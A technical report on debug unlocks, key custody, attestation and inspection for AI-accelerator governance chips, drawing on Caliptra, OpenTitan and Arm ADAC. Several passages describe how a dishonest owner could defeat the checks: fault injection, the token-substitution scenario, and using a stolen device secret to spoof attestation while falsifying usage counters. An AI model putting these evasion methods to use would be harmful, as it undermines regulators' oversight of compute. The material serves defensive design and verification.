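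CHIPS Alliance says its more open states are for "debug or field analysis" but doesn't argue for them at length. Google's data on defective chips, described earlier, suggest why data-centre operators would want this access. Chipmakers couldn't reproduce many of the faults in their own laboratories, and an unlock would let engineers study a chip in the server where it fails.

Caliptra meets some of OpenTitan's conditions. It issues a fresh challenge, and a chip needs a cold restart to go from unlocked to locked. But CHIPS Alliance doesn't describe a time limit, so a server that stays on for months could stay unlocked the whole time. Caliptra protects against a hidden takeover by clearing the secrets before unlocking, which limits what an attacker can steal but doesn't stop them from controlling the processor.

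Each policy suits the hardware it was written for. An OpenTitan chip does little besides security, so almost any debug access would expose something sensitive. Caliptra is a tiny part of a large and expensive chip, and most of that chip's faults will be outside Caliptra. A governance chip could follow OpenTitan's rule for the governance block and Caliptra's for the arithmetic units. Under Caliptra's scheme, the maker would offer unlock levels for the arithmetic units but never authorise a key for the lowest level, which opens Caliptra itself.

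The two designs also differ in the debug access they allow in the final production state, which both call PROD_END. Neither lets a chip enter RMA from there. An OpenTitan chip in PROD_END therefore has no way to regain debug access and can only move to the scrap state. A Caliptra chip cannot be reopened permanently, but a signed unlock can still reopen it temporarily, as in ordinary production.

An inspector could easily miss that a PROD_END chip can be unlocked, because the access table in CHIPS Alliance's provisioning guide has a row for an unlocked production chip but none for an unlocked PROD_END chip. The hardware specification includes both. A maker could close Caliptra completely by setting the number of authorised keys to zero, since the chip rejects any unlock level above that number. But the maker's firmware writes this number at every start, so an inspector would have to check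 the firmware as well as the fuses.

### Passwords, replay and provisioning mistakes

The raw-unlock token is the only password that all chips of a design have to share, because a raw chip's fuses hold nothing to distinguish it from the others. A leak would do less damage than the ProASIC3's shared factory key did, since a production chip can't return to the raw state. But a thief with stolen raw chips and the token could open their test functions and perhaps run them as accelerators without any governance function. This danger is greatest while chips are moving from the wafer factory to the company that finishes them.

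Caliptra's circuits contain only a hash of the unlock token, so someone who photographs them can't recover the token itself. However, Caliptra also has a raw unlock that lasts only until the next reset, and according to CHIPS Alliance, software performs it using the hashed value. Hashing therefore wouldn't protect this temporary unlock from someone who had extracted that value from the circuit or the design files.

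OpenTitan requires each chip to have its own RMA password but lets the maker decide whether test passwords also differ from chip to chip. A unique RMA password is useless after one use because its chip has permanently moved to the RMA state. If a maker used one RMA password for a whole product line, anyone who saw it during one repair could unlock every other chip still in the production state.

Caliptra's manufacturing debug also uses a fixed password, a 256-bit value whose hash is stored in the chip's fuses. The chip issues no random challenge, so someone who records the password can reuse it. CHIPS Alliance chose this simpler method because manufacturing takes place in an authorised company's facility. The choice is reasonable if every chip enters the production state before leaving that facility, but it is riskier for engineering samples that a maker ships in the manufacturing state.

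The challenge in the production unlock prevents simple replay, but the code has had flaws. *Mjolnir* (2026), a study that used AI agents to search root-of-trust firmware and circuit designs for vulnerabilities, lists several in Caliptra:

| Flaw | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The chip didn't check that the token was for that particular device (CVE-2026-11836, low severity) | Permission for one chip might open another |
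| The chip accepted an unlock when the key-hash fuse was blank or erased | A level that the maker thought was closed might be open |
| The chip hashed the public keys in memory that other components could change | An attacker might swap the keys between the hash check and the signature check |
| The chip could program its device secret while the debug-intent pin was high | The chip might receive its secret at a time when debug could open |

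The missing device check would matter more for governance than its low rating suggests. Suppose a regulator agrees to let an owner debug chip A, which is faulty. The owner starts the unlock on chip B and sends the regulator chip A's identifier with chip B's random number. The regulator signs what looks like a token for chip A. If chip B checks the random number but not the identifier, it will accept the token. This scenario is an inference from the message format. The developers have since fixed the flaw. However, the list of checks in CHIPS Alliance's start-up specification doesn't mention comparing the returned identifier with the chip's own, so another team following it could repeat the mistake.

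Provisioning a chip in the wrong order can also leave it open to unauthorized access. The maker has to burn the unlock-key hashes in the manufacturing state and then lock that section of the fuses. If it leaves some of the eight slots blank and forgets the lock, someone who can write to the fuses later might add their own key. A chip shipped while still in the manufacturing state would have its chip-level debug port open. But moving a chip to production too early can ruin it, because nobody can go back to add missing settings.

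None of these checks helps if an attacker can change the result electrically, as Plin did with a laser on the RP2350. CHIPS Alliance requires redundancy in Caliptra's life-cycle logic, but it only recommends other defences against faults and treats attacks that open the chip's package as out of scope. The owner of a governance chip could attempt both fault attacks and attacks that open the package.

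### Arm's standard and certificate-based proposals

Caliptra ties each level of access to one pair of keys. Certificates allow finer control, because a maker can give a contractor a certificate that permits only certain work. Arm, which licenses processor designs to many chipmakers, uses certificates in its Authenticated Debug Access Control (ADAC) standard. The standard defines the certificates, the tokens, and the commands for authentication and for changing the life-cycle state (Arm, 2022). Trusted Firmware-M's *ADAC (Authenticated Debug Access Control)* explains that the protocol sits above the physical connection, so it isn't tied to a particular kind of port.

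A debugger presents a chain of certificates that leads back to a key the chip trusts. Each certificate can limit what the next one allows. The tests in *PSA ADAC Scenarios* require a chip to reject a certificate meant for a different role or life-cycle state, and to reject a chain whose certificates contradict each other. If a debugger requests a permission that its certificate excludes, authentication still succeeds, but the chip withholds that permission. On a governance chip, the certificate at the top of the chain could prevent every certificate below it from allowing debug access to the governance block.

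ADAC leaves much of the policy to the chip's designer. Trusted Firmware-M's *ADAC implementation for RSE platform* describes one set of choices, for Arm's root-of-trust subsystem. Debugging any part of the confidential-computing system requires a reset before the session and another to end it. The chip's attestation should also differ while such debugging is on. Ideally, the chip would authenticate the debugger and apply the permissions at the same point during start-up, so that nobody could tamper with the permissions in between. The limits of the first start-up stage make this difficult.

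In *Cultivating Security*, Vafaei, Saha and colleagues propose that the chip should also prove its identity to the debugger. Otherwise, an impostor could collect private code and test data that the maker sends during a remote session. A central server keeps a separate signing key for each chip and issues a debug certificate for one chip at a time, so a stolen key opens only one chip, though someone who stole the server's database could open all of them.

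The scheme has five kinds of access. The highest general level lets a developer debug the security processor. Lower levels allow debugging only on the rest of the chip, though some of them also let the developer send requests to the security processor. A small circuit enforces these limits by filtering commands at the debug registers. In a prototype built around CVA6, an open-source processor, the circuit added 5% to the debug module's area and 13% to its power. Relative to the processor and debug module together, the increases were about 1% and 3%, which would be negligible on an accelerator.

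The paper doesn't describe a fresh challenge like Caliptra's, so a developer might be able to reuse a certificate on the same chip. Expiry dates would help only if the chip had a clock that its owner couldn't turn back. For a governance chip, a per-chip certificate combined with a random challenge would be stronger than either alone.

*Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) defines life-cycle stages by who has custody of the chip. Its design, CITADEL, assumes that a chip first powers on in a test facility that may be untrustworthy, then goes through packaging, deployment, recall and end of life. The chip and the company that builds it into a product authenticate each other at deployment. A designer can divide deployment into a stage for each new user, or merge recall with end of life so that recalled chips can't return to the market.

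Recording each change of custody would suit export-controlled chips, because a regulator could see that a chip had changed hands and withhold permissions until it approved the new owner. But a smuggler would not record the transfer, so the chip would stay in its previous owner's life-cycle state. The regulator would need a location check or an inspection to discover that the chip had moved.

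## Who holds the unlock keys and how others can check the lock

A signed debug unlock protects a chip from everyone except whoever holds the signing key. Ordinary customers accept this because they already trust the maker with the chip's design and firmware, but rival states have less reason to accept it.

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, and each checked reports from the other's chips. US officials would worry that the Chinese government could order Huawei, a Chinese company that makes some of the country's accelerators, to unlock chips in a secret data centre so that someone could lower their usage counters. Chinese officials would worry that the US government could order Nvidia to sign unlocks for its chips in Chinese data centres. A US intelligence agency could then use them to copy a model's weights or stop the chips from working.

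On a chip with Caliptra, the agency would also need either a person on site or control of a management controller wired to the debug-intent pin.

### The dispute over the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia over fears of this kind about the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia designed for China to stay within US export limits. The US government had let H20 sales resume about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

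TRT World quotes the CAC's two reasons for summoning Nvidia: US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and US experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator cited three Chinese laws on cybersecurity and data, and asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

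In its statement, the CAC named neither the experts nor a specific flaw. It gave grounds for suspicion but no evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor.

Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post on the company's blog, Reber went further and argued that GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Reber says that such controls create single points of failure, and that optional software under the user's control is not a hardware backdoor. Reber also cites the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip from 1993, as a warning.

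The Clipper chip is a useful precedent for key custody. Each chip had its own key, which the government split between two agencies so that neither could decrypt messages alone. Splitting the key did not stop dishonest users, however. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that they could get around the scheme without either half of the key. The chip used a 16-bit check value to confirm that each message carried the data the agencies needed, and a user could try about 65,000 possibilities to find a fake value that passed.

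Nvidia's denial of backdoors also covers only remote access. It would still be true if a debug port opened for a signed request from someone physically at the server, and Nvidia publishes little about that kind of access. So Nvidia could hold an unlock key that worries a buyer without contradicting its denial.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but wouldn't say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia began requiring emerging cloud providers outside the United States to run location-checking software. The system covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses server data and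 communication delays to judge whether they are at authorised sites (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*).

These developments, along with Foster's account of his talks with Nvidia, support the CAC's claim that tracking technology was mature, but not its claim about remote shutdown. They also weaken Reber's distinction, because the software is no longer optional for those providers. But the providers know the software is there, unlike a hidden circuit, and nothing published connects it to debug access.

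### Ways to divide control of the keys

More statements from Nvidia are unlikely to reassure China, but the two sides could negotiate over who can unlock a chip. The table compares six arrangements. Some can be combined, such as joint signatures with a separate set of keys for each chip.

| Arrangement | Who can cheat | Who can block a repair | What one stolen key opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker alone | The maker, or a government that can compel it | The maker | Every chip that accepts the key |
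| Regulator alone | The regulator or its government | The regulator | Every chip that accepts the key |
| Joint signatures from all holders | Only all the holders together | Any one holder | Nothing without the other keys |
| A different key for each chip | Whoever holds the set of keys | The same holder | One chip |
| Public log of unlocks | The key holder, but others can see it | The key holder or the log's operator | Every chip that accepts the key, but with a public record |
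| No unlock | Nobody, by this route | The design itself, for good | There is no key to steal |

If only the maker holds the key, repairs are quick because the people who approve an unlock also understand the fault. Giving the key to a regulator instead would reassure the regulator's own government, but a foreign buyer would probably trust the regulator even less than the maker, which at least has a commercial reason to keep its customers.

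Joint signatures address both fears. If a chip requires signatures from *k* of *n* holders, any *k* holders can open it and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block a repair. Suppose the holders are the maker, the verifying state and the buyer state. If two signatures are enough, the maker and its own government could open the chip over the other state's objection. Requiring all three prevents this, but lets any one holder block a repair.

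Refusing to unlock chips would do limited damage. At Google's defect rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need about 500 unlocks over its lifetime if makers examined every defective chip, and fewer than 50 if they examined only the share that Google sends back. If one state vetoed every unlock, the owner would have to replace up to 0.5% of the cluster without a full diagnosis, while the other chips kept working. With so few requests, the holders could keep their keys offline and examine each case.

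Vetoes over firmware updates are more dangerous. Petrie and colleagues suggest that flexHEG chips could stop working unless they install an update regularly, perhaps every three months, and that anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could control their rules. Any state able to withhold a required update would have an off-switch for the whole cluster. Petrie and Aarne would require approval from enough pre-specified stakeholders, and would allow different approval requirements for different kinds of update. But they also say that an update could change the rules for later updates. If debug access used the same system, a majority could vote to remove another holder's veto over unlocks, so the chip should store the requirement for each holder's consent in fuses.

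Caliptra might support two key holders without new circuitry. Its production unlock already requires two signatures, so the maker could hold one private key and a regulator the other. Caliptra's designers don't propose this. The arrangement would fail if someone broke one of the two signature algorithms, because the holder of the other key could then forge the missing signature and unlock chips alone.

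If each of 100,000 chips has its own key, somebody has to store 100,000 keys. The holder can save space by calculating every key from one master secret, but then anyone who steals that secret can unlock every chip.

A public log would work like the ones used to detect wrongly issued website certificates. The key holder would submit each unlock request to the log, and the log's operator would return a signed receipt. The chip would have to require that receipt before unlocking, since otherwise a dishonest key holder could skip the log. Others can use the log to detect cheating only afterwards, but they can also check it against the chip's own count if the chip burns a fuse at every unlock. If the chip's fuses show three unlocks and the log shows two, someone has unlocked the chip without logging it.

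A debug port with no unlock suits the governance block better than the arithmetic units, because the governance block would need few repairs. Leaving out the unlock doesn't help if the owner can force the port open with a laser or a voltage fault.

The maker also holds two other keys that none of these arrangements controls, one of which signs firmware. CHIPS Alliance lets a Caliptra chip require a second firmware signature from the owner, so the maker can't install altered firmware without the owner's help. This protects a buyer state, but not a verifying state that suspects the maker and owner of working together.

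The other key signs identity certificates. A maker wanting to help its government cheat could certify a key stored on an ordinary computer, which would then send valid-looking reports for a chip that didn't exist. CHIPS Alliance warned of a related attack on the first version of Caliptra, in which someone at the factory submits their own certificate request in place of the chip's. States that share control of unlocks would need to share control of these certificates too, or at least compare the number issued with the number of chips made.

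### Checking the debug state from a distance

A regulator can check a chip's debug state through attestation. The regulator's server sends a random number, and the chip signs it along with a summary of its firmware and settings. The server follows a chain of certificates from the signing key back to the chip's maker. In Caliptra, the maker certifies the chip's permanent identity key. That key certifies a second identity key, which can incorporate a secret added by the owner, and the second key certifies a third that is tied to the firmware and the debug state.

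An unlocked chip should fail this check in two ways. The server can reject the debug flag in the chip's firmware certificate. The dummy device secret also produces keys that the maker has never certified, so the certificate chain doesn't lead back to the maker. The broken chain is the stronger protection because it doesn't depend on the firmware to read and report the debug state correctly.

*Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reports on an outside review of Caliptra by the security company NCC Group. One of Microsoft's aims for the review was to check that certificates issued under debug do not chain to the identity signed by the maker. None of the review's 26 findings concerned this aim, but that is only mild reassurance because two consultants had 30 person-days for all of Caliptra's firmware.

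Two of the findings were high-risk, and both could have affected attestation:

| Flaw | Possible effect | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Another part of the chip could take over a shared hashing circuit while Caliptra was checking new firmware | Caliptra might check clean firmware but run malicious firmware | Caliptra now uses a private hashing circuit for this check |
| A request from one program could change the signing key used for another | A chip's signature might not match its own certificate, so an honest chip could fail | The developers corrected the code |

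By 13 October 2023 the developers had fixed every issue except an informational one, which they documented as intended behaviour. But the consultants reviewed code that predates version 1.0, and CHIPS Alliance added Caliptra Subsystem only in July 2025. The 2023 review is therefore not evidence that Subsystem's production unlock, described in the previous section, is secure.

Kisliakov and colleagues also warned that an attacker could inject a fault as the firmware reads a setting such as "debug enabled". They recommended reading such settings several times and storing them so that no single flipped bit changes their meaning. The developers opened a task to improve how Caliptra encodes its security state, but the July 2025 specification still represents a locked production chip as 111 and an unlocked one as 011, a difference of one bit. A chip's builder may protect that bit in other ways.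 If not, a well-timed fault might make an unlocked chip omit the debug flag, and the regulator would have to rely on the broken chain.

Nvidia's confidential computing keeps a customer's data secret from the company running the server. On the H100, it can be off, fully on or in developer mode. Developer mode follows the same steps as the full mode, but it disables the protections and turns on the performance counters so that programmers can study their software. The server's operator can select it without a signed unlock from Nvidia. This is different from opening a hardware debug port, but a regulator would also have to watch for it and should accept reports only from the full mode. The full mode disables the counters for outside users, so a usage meter built on them would need its own protected way to read them.

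### When the signing key has already leaked

Attestation proves that whoever replied has the chip's key. It can't prove that the reply came from the chip.

Suppose an owner exploits a flaw in an unlock in March to copy the device secret. Caliptra should have erased its working copy before the port opened, but a bug or an injected fault could prevent this. The owner then locks the chip again, and it passes every check. In April the owner reopens debugging and puts the stolen secret on an ordinary computer, which can calculate the chip's identity key and use it to issue a new certificate, without a debug flag, for approved firmware. The computer then answers the regulator while the real chip runs with its counters under the owner's control.

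Asking more often wouldn't help, because the computer can answer every time. A timed location check wouldn't help either if the computer were in the same building as the chip. What was stolen would keep working until the regulator discovered the theft and canceled the certificate, because Caliptra's identity certificates are valid until the end of the year 9999.

Caliptra offers a partial remedy. A chip's buyer can burn up to 32 bytes of new random data into the fuses, which changes the second identity in the chain. Someone who stole the device secret earlier can't calculate the new identity. CHIPS Alliance designed this to protect owners from thieves in the supply chain, but a regulator could also use it after a suspicious unlock. An inspector would have to add the data and register the new identity in person, because the old key can no longer prove which device is replying.

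This remedy needs space in the fuses, which is limited, and a previous owner may have used it up. CHIPS Alliance also says that the method doesn't protect against someone who reads the fuses after the new data is in place, for example while a chip is away for repair. A dishonest owner could repeat the original attack once the inspector had left. It may be simpler to permanently cancel a governance chip's identity after any unlock that reached the governance block.

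### Inspecting the chips in person

An inspector can check things that attestation can't. The quickest check is to read the life-cycle state directly by connecting a trusted reader to Caliptra's life-cycle port. This could confirm within minutes that a chip is in production and not in the RMA state. The inspector should restart the chip first, because a temporary unlock doesn't show in the life-cycle state. Where the design allows, the inspector should also read the stored hashes of the unlock keys and compare them with the agreed ones.

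Probing the ports takes longer. The inspector sends every possible JTAG instruction and compares the responses with the maker's list. An eight-bit instruction register has only 256 codes, so this part is easy. The inspector also looks for debug contacts on the circuit board and tries to connect to them. This would catch a port left open by mistake or an undocumented command that responds. It could miss a command that gives no response without a key, and it wouldn't find registers that attackers reach through software, as in Operation Triangulation.

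Teardown is the most thorough method. A laboratory removes the package, photographs the circuits layer by layer and compares them with a reference. This can reveal a cut wire, an added connection or a repaired fuse. The laboratory can save work by examining only the relevant parts, such as the governance block. If that block covers 0.1% of an 800-square-millimetre chip, the blocks from 300 chips total 240 square millimetres, less than a third of the area of one whole chip.

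### How many chips to test

Teardown destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If a fraction *f* of the chips has been altered, each randomly chosen chip has a probability of 1 − *f* of being clean. The probability that all *n* chips in the sample are clean is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With 1% of the chips altered and a sample of 300, this gives 1 − 0.99^300 = 1 − 0.049, or about 95%.

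| Share of chips altered | Chance of detection with 300 chips | Chips needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost 100% | 5 |
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

The size of the cluster hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, the last figure falls to about 26,000.

How well sampling works depends on what the owner is trying to hide. To conceal a large training run, the owner has to falsify the usage count on most of the cluster, so checking a handful of chips would probably expose it. An owner who steals one identity key to fake the location of one smuggled chip needs to open only that chip, and a sample of 300 chips from 100,000 would have a 0.3% chance of including it.

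This fits the standard Petrie and Aarne set for flexHEG. They argue that an enclosure used only for verification doesn't have to stop every break-in, as long as nobody can tamper with many devices unnoticed.

The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise an altered chip. If they recognise one with probability *d*, the chance of detection becomes 1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*. If they miss half of the altered chips, they must test 598 chips instead of 299 for the same 95% chance. If the laboratory wrongly flags 1% of clean chips, it will flag about three in a sample of 300 unaltered chips, so both sides need an agreed way to re-examine disputed chips.

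The sample also has to be random. The owner should hand over a complete list of serial numbers before anyone draws the sample, and then leave the chips where they are. Both sides could contribute to the random numbers so that neither controls the draw. Even a perfectly random sample covers only chips on the list, so it provides no evidence about data centres the owner never declared.

The cost of tearing down a sample of chips isn't a serious obstacle for a large cluster. If an accelerator costs $30,000, destroying 300 of them costs $9 million, or 0.3% of the $3 billion price of 100,000. Inspectors could also check the life-cycle state and ports of several thousand chips and tear down only a few hundred.

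Owners and makers might object more to what the laboratory could learn. Ion-beam imaging has recovered information about stored bits from the RP2350's fuse memory, and a laboratory that could read a chip's device secret could impersonate the chip, so the regulator should cancel each sampled chip's identity before the chip leaves the building. The maker would also want limits on photographs of its proprietary circuits. Those limits would be easier to arrange if the governance block is separate and its design is public.

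### What a teardown can miss

Some tampering leaves no physical trace. A temporary unlock ends when the chip restarts, and unless the design burns a fuse each time, nothing in the silicon records it. An owner who uses a circuit to cause voltage faults can unsolder it before inspectors arrive. False values in ordinary memory disappear when the power is cut, and copying an identity key leaves the original unchanged.

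Photographs can also miss changes to the silicon itself. A factory can alter how a transistor behaves by changing the impurities added to it, without changing its visible shape. Comparing chips with one another won't reveal a hidden function that they all contain. A buyer state would need a trustworthy design to compare the chips with, and would need to be confident that it understood the whole design, including any weakness that looked like an ordinary mistake.

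A teardown also cannot show who is able to unlock the chip. The fuses hold only a hash of the public keys. An inspector can confirm that the hash matches the keys the parties agreed on, but cannot tell whether someone has copied the private keys.

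## Validating a governance chip without leaving access behind

An inspector can check that a chip's lock matches the agreed design, but only the maker can establish that the design works. The maker must do this during development, when its engineers still need the debug and test access that the lock will block.

The example in this section is a new accelerator with a licence-checking block that holds an identity key, a hash of the public key for checking licences, and an allowance that falls as the accelerator works. The block sends the arithmetic units a single decision, to run or stop. *When a Patch is Not Enough* (Dessouky, Gens and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual industry process, in which a company sets security objectives, tests the design before manufacture and then tests the finished chip. The sequence below adapts that process to a chip whose owner may be the attacker.

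| Stage | What the team tests | Access open | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before manufacture | Security rules, in simulation and emulation | Everything, but only in a model | Every rule holds on the final circuit |
| Engineering samples | Whether licensing works at all | Scan, debug and a bypass for the licence check | The block works without the bypass, and the team can account for every sample |
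| Locked parts | The same functions again | Only what a customer gets | The team can explain any difference from the samples |
| The lock itself | Every port, state change, reset and rescue path | Only what a tester can force open | Nothing opens without permission |
| Attack testing | Whether outsiders can break the chip | What an owner has, plus the design documents | No known attack is cheap enough to repeat across a cluster |
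| Deployment | Whether chips in use stay sound | Short signed reports, with more access on returned parts | None, because this stage lasts as long as the chips do |

### Writing the security properties

Designers describe a circuit in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies what each register will hold after each clock tick. Software turns this code into gates. A security property is a rule that the circuit must never break. Engineers can write many such rules as assertions, lines of code that raise an error if the rule is broken in simulation. Formal verification tools analyze every input sequence their model allows and try to either prove the rule or find a sequence that breaks it.

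One property for the licence block concerns the identity key. In words, nothing that leaves the test port of a locked production chip may depend on the key. In logic, for any two runs with the same inputs but different keys,

chip in production and locked throughout ⇒ test output₁(*t*) = test output₂(*t*) at every tick *t*

A tool can check that the test outputs don't depend on the key by giving two copies of the circuit different keys and the same inputs, then searching for a clock cycle in which their test outputs differ. The rule needs one exception, for finished signatures. JTAG's board-test instructions can read the chip's ordinary pins, and a signed report leaving through those pins depends on the key. The engineers can safely exclude finished signatures because they are public.

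Another property protects the allowance, *A*, from forgery. In words, the allowance of a production chip may rise only when the block has accepted a genuine licence:

chip in production at *t*, and *A*(*t* + 1) > *A*(*t*) ⇒ block accepted a licence at *t*

This rule isn't tied to JTAG, scan or any other specific route, so it also covers routes the engineers have forgotten. It needs a companion rule that the allowance is zero whenever the chip leaves test mode, because otherwise someone could load a large allowance before leaving. OpenTitan's *Secure Hardware Design Guidelines* recommend a reset on both entering and leaving scan mode, which would zero the allowance if the reset covers it.

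Both properties can pass without testing anything. For example, if an engineer fixes the model in a test state for convenience, the modeled chip never enters its production state and neither property can fail. The team should therefore confirm that the model reaches the relevant state. It should also deliberately introduce a flaw into a copy of the design, such as connecting the key to the test port, and check that the tool reports a violation.

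Emulation loads the chip design into reconfigurable hardware, where it runs much faster than in a simulator. That makes it practical to start the real firmware and test a complete debug unlock. But an emulator uses substitutes for the fuses and the power supply, so it can't show how the real chip will respond to a sudden voltage drop.

After these checks pass in RTL, the team has to repeat the important ones on the final gates, with the scan chains in place, because design tools usually insert the chains later. OpenTitan also warns that the software that generates the gates may delete duplicate security circuits because they look redundant.

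### What these checks find and miss

In the HACK@DAC contest, teams look for security bugs that organisers have planted in an open chip design. In *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) analysed altered versions of OpenTitan from this contest and a sister event in 2024 and 2025. Simulation tests exposed a life-cycle controller that left scan and debug on in the production state, which would be about the worst fault a governance chip could have.

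Information-flow analysis, which checks rules like the one for the identity key, showed that parts of an AES key could reach a register that software can read. An automatic code checker flagged a power controller that skipped an integrity check on the start-up code. Paria and colleagues conclude that no single method provides enough coverage. Their examples show which kinds of fault each method can catch, but not how often it catches them.

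In the 2018 contest, 54 teams spent 12 weeks looking for planted bugs and missed some of them. Dessouky and colleagues then used one of the missed bugs to build an attack that needed only software. The hardest bugs to detect involved interactions between modules. The licence block has this problem too, because its decision has to reach arithmetic units that other engineers designed.

NVDLA, an open-source accelerator from Nvidia, shows what can go wrong at such a boundary. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, simulated the module that receives configuration requests and passes them to the rest of the accelerator. They sent 31 requests, and the module forwarded 30 of them to working parts of the chip without checking who had sent them. The remaining request was for an unused address. The module couldn't have checked the sender's privileges, because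 the 50-bit request format has no field for them.

This doesn't prove that NVDLA is insecure in use, because the chip around it might filter requests first. But if a similar module could reach the licence block's registers, the block would need to check requests itself.

Researchers have used AI to write security properties since at least 2023. In 2026, several groups measured how well AI writes these properties or finds bugs directly. Tan and Sturton (2026), in *CHARGE*, and Tashdid, Tasnia and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested their tools on planted bugs from the 2018, 2019 and 2021 contests. Tarek, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Assertain*, counted correct assertions instead. *Mjolnir*, the study that found flaws in Caliptra's debug unlock, also measured how many known bugs its AI agents could find.

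| Work | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and Sturton | 42 planted bugs | Assertions detected 27 |
| Tashdid and colleagues | 48 planted bugs | Identified the weakness in 39 cases and wrote correct properties for 33 |
| Tarek and colleagues | 11 hardware designs | 395 correct assertions, compared with 245 from GPT-5 alone |
| *Mjolnir* | 34 known bugs in Caliptra's core firmware | Found 17 with one model and 10 with another |

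The AI's results depend heavily on the guidance it gets. When Tan and Sturton asked GPT-4.1 for assertions without further guidance, it caught one of the 14 bugs in the 2021 design. With their method, which leads the model through a catalogue of hardware weaknesses from general to specific, GPT-4.1 and two other models each caught 11. The best models now available are well ahead of all three and would probably do better.

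Their tool detected five of the seven bugs in JTAG and debug modules. It also detected both bugs in the module that controls OpenPiton's register locks, including one where unlocking JTAG opened every lock. Tashdid and colleagues missed both. They found that their tool failed most often where the documentation was vague, as with a JTAG "password accepted" flag whose reset behaviour nobody had specified. A team can fix that with little effort by documenting what every security register should do at every kind of reset.

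Tan and Sturton leave information flow out of scope, so their tool wouldn't generate the rule for the identity key. It also did worse on longer modules. Modules with bugs it missed averaged 872 lines of code, compared with 355 for those where it succeeded, which is another reason to keep the governance block small.

People make mistakes in these properties too. Three of the human-written properties that Tan and Sturton used for comparison were wrong where the AI's were right. One of the three specified the wrong address range.

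A count of correct assertions is weaker evidence than a count of detected bugs. On a JTAG debug module, Tarek and colleagues obtained 30 correct assertions, compared with 12 from GPT-5 alone. But one of their sample properties for another design requires every debug read to return one of two fixed values, and any debug port that gave engineers useful information would violate it. They treat such violations as gaps in the architecture, which may help a designer but doesn't show that the chip has a fault.

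*Mjolnir* tested more recent models on real bugs, and its best run still missed half of them. With the weaker model, the agents initially found 18 known bugs, but the reviewing agents wrongly dismissed eight. Repeating the scan helps, since 16 of the 25 issues found across five runs on Caliptra's runtime firmware appeared in only one run. But the bugs that both models missed included failures of locks that should hold across a reset, which a governance chip depends on.

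One $146 scan of OpenTitan's top-level circuit design produced five findings, and the maintainers confirmed all of them. At that price, a team has little reason not to scan after every significant change. The method can't confirm that a defence against injected faults is missing, though, because simulating a module doesn't reproduce the physical attack.

*Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) reports that nobody has yet developed AI methods dedicated to securing systems that join several dies in one package. If an accelerator has its licence block on one die and some of its arithmetic units on another, engineers will have to write the rules for the link between them largely by hand.

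### Engineering samples with their own keys

Engineering samples need open scan and debug access, and a way to run without a licence. Some samples will probably leave the maker's control, as Apple's development iPhones did, so they should share no trusted keys with production chips. The maker can set up a separate key tree for each group, with a root key that certifies the keys below it.

| Purpose | Samples | Production chips |
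|---|---|---|
| Proving identity | Certificates lead to a sample root | Certificates lead to the production root |
| Signing firmware | A development key, which can sign builds with the licence check off | A release key |
| Signing licences | A test key, with each licence naming one sample | The licence issuer's real key |
| Signing debug unlocks | A laboratory key | The agreed key holders, if the chip allows unlocks |

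The regulator's server accepts a report only if its signature is valid, its certificates lead to the production root, and debug is closed. A sample fails this check even if someone makes it hide its debug state, because its certificates lead to a different root.

Production chips must also reject the samples' firmware and licences. The safest way is to leave the key hashes out of the circuit design and burn in one set when the maker decides whether a chip will be a sample or a production chip. If every chip contained both sets and chose between them by life-cycle state, one misread fuse could make a production chip accept firmware that has no licence check.

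OpenTitan recommends mixing the life-cycle state into each chip's keys. If the maker also does this, a sample that someone managed to switch to production would get a different identity key. The recommendation isn't specific to samples, so applying it to them is an inference. The maker should also mark each sample permanently in its fuses and never resell one as a production part.

On the samples, the team tries licences that are valid, expired, altered, already used or meant for another chip. It runs the allowance down to zero and confirms that the arithmetic units stop, then cuts the power partway through an update to check whether the chip keeps an allowance it should have lost. The team uses scan and debug to find out why a test fails. Before moving on, it should be able to run all the tests without the bypass. It should also list every debug function it used, because each one needs a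 test on locked parts.

### Repeating the tests on locked parts

A test on an open sample shows how the chip behaves with its debug signals on. Many circuits use those signals, and some may behave differently when the signals are off.

Suppose the allowance falls under this condition:

count down = accelerator working OR debug open

An engineer added the second term so that the counter would keep moving while a debugger stepped through the firmware. Suppose a wiring mistake leaves the "accelerator working" signal permanently off. On an open sample, the second term still makes the allowance fall to zero and the accelerator stops, so the chip passes the test. On a locked part, neither signal is ever on, so the allowance never falls and one licence lasts forever.

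A sample can mislead in other ways. Caliptra replaces its secrets with dummy values when debug opens, so tests with debug open never exercise the real ones. A laboratory script may set a register that the production firmware fails to set. OpenTitan notes that fault sensors need careful adjustment to detect attacks without constantly resetting the chip. A team that switched the sensors off during bring-up wouldn't discover a bad adjustment until it tested locked parts.

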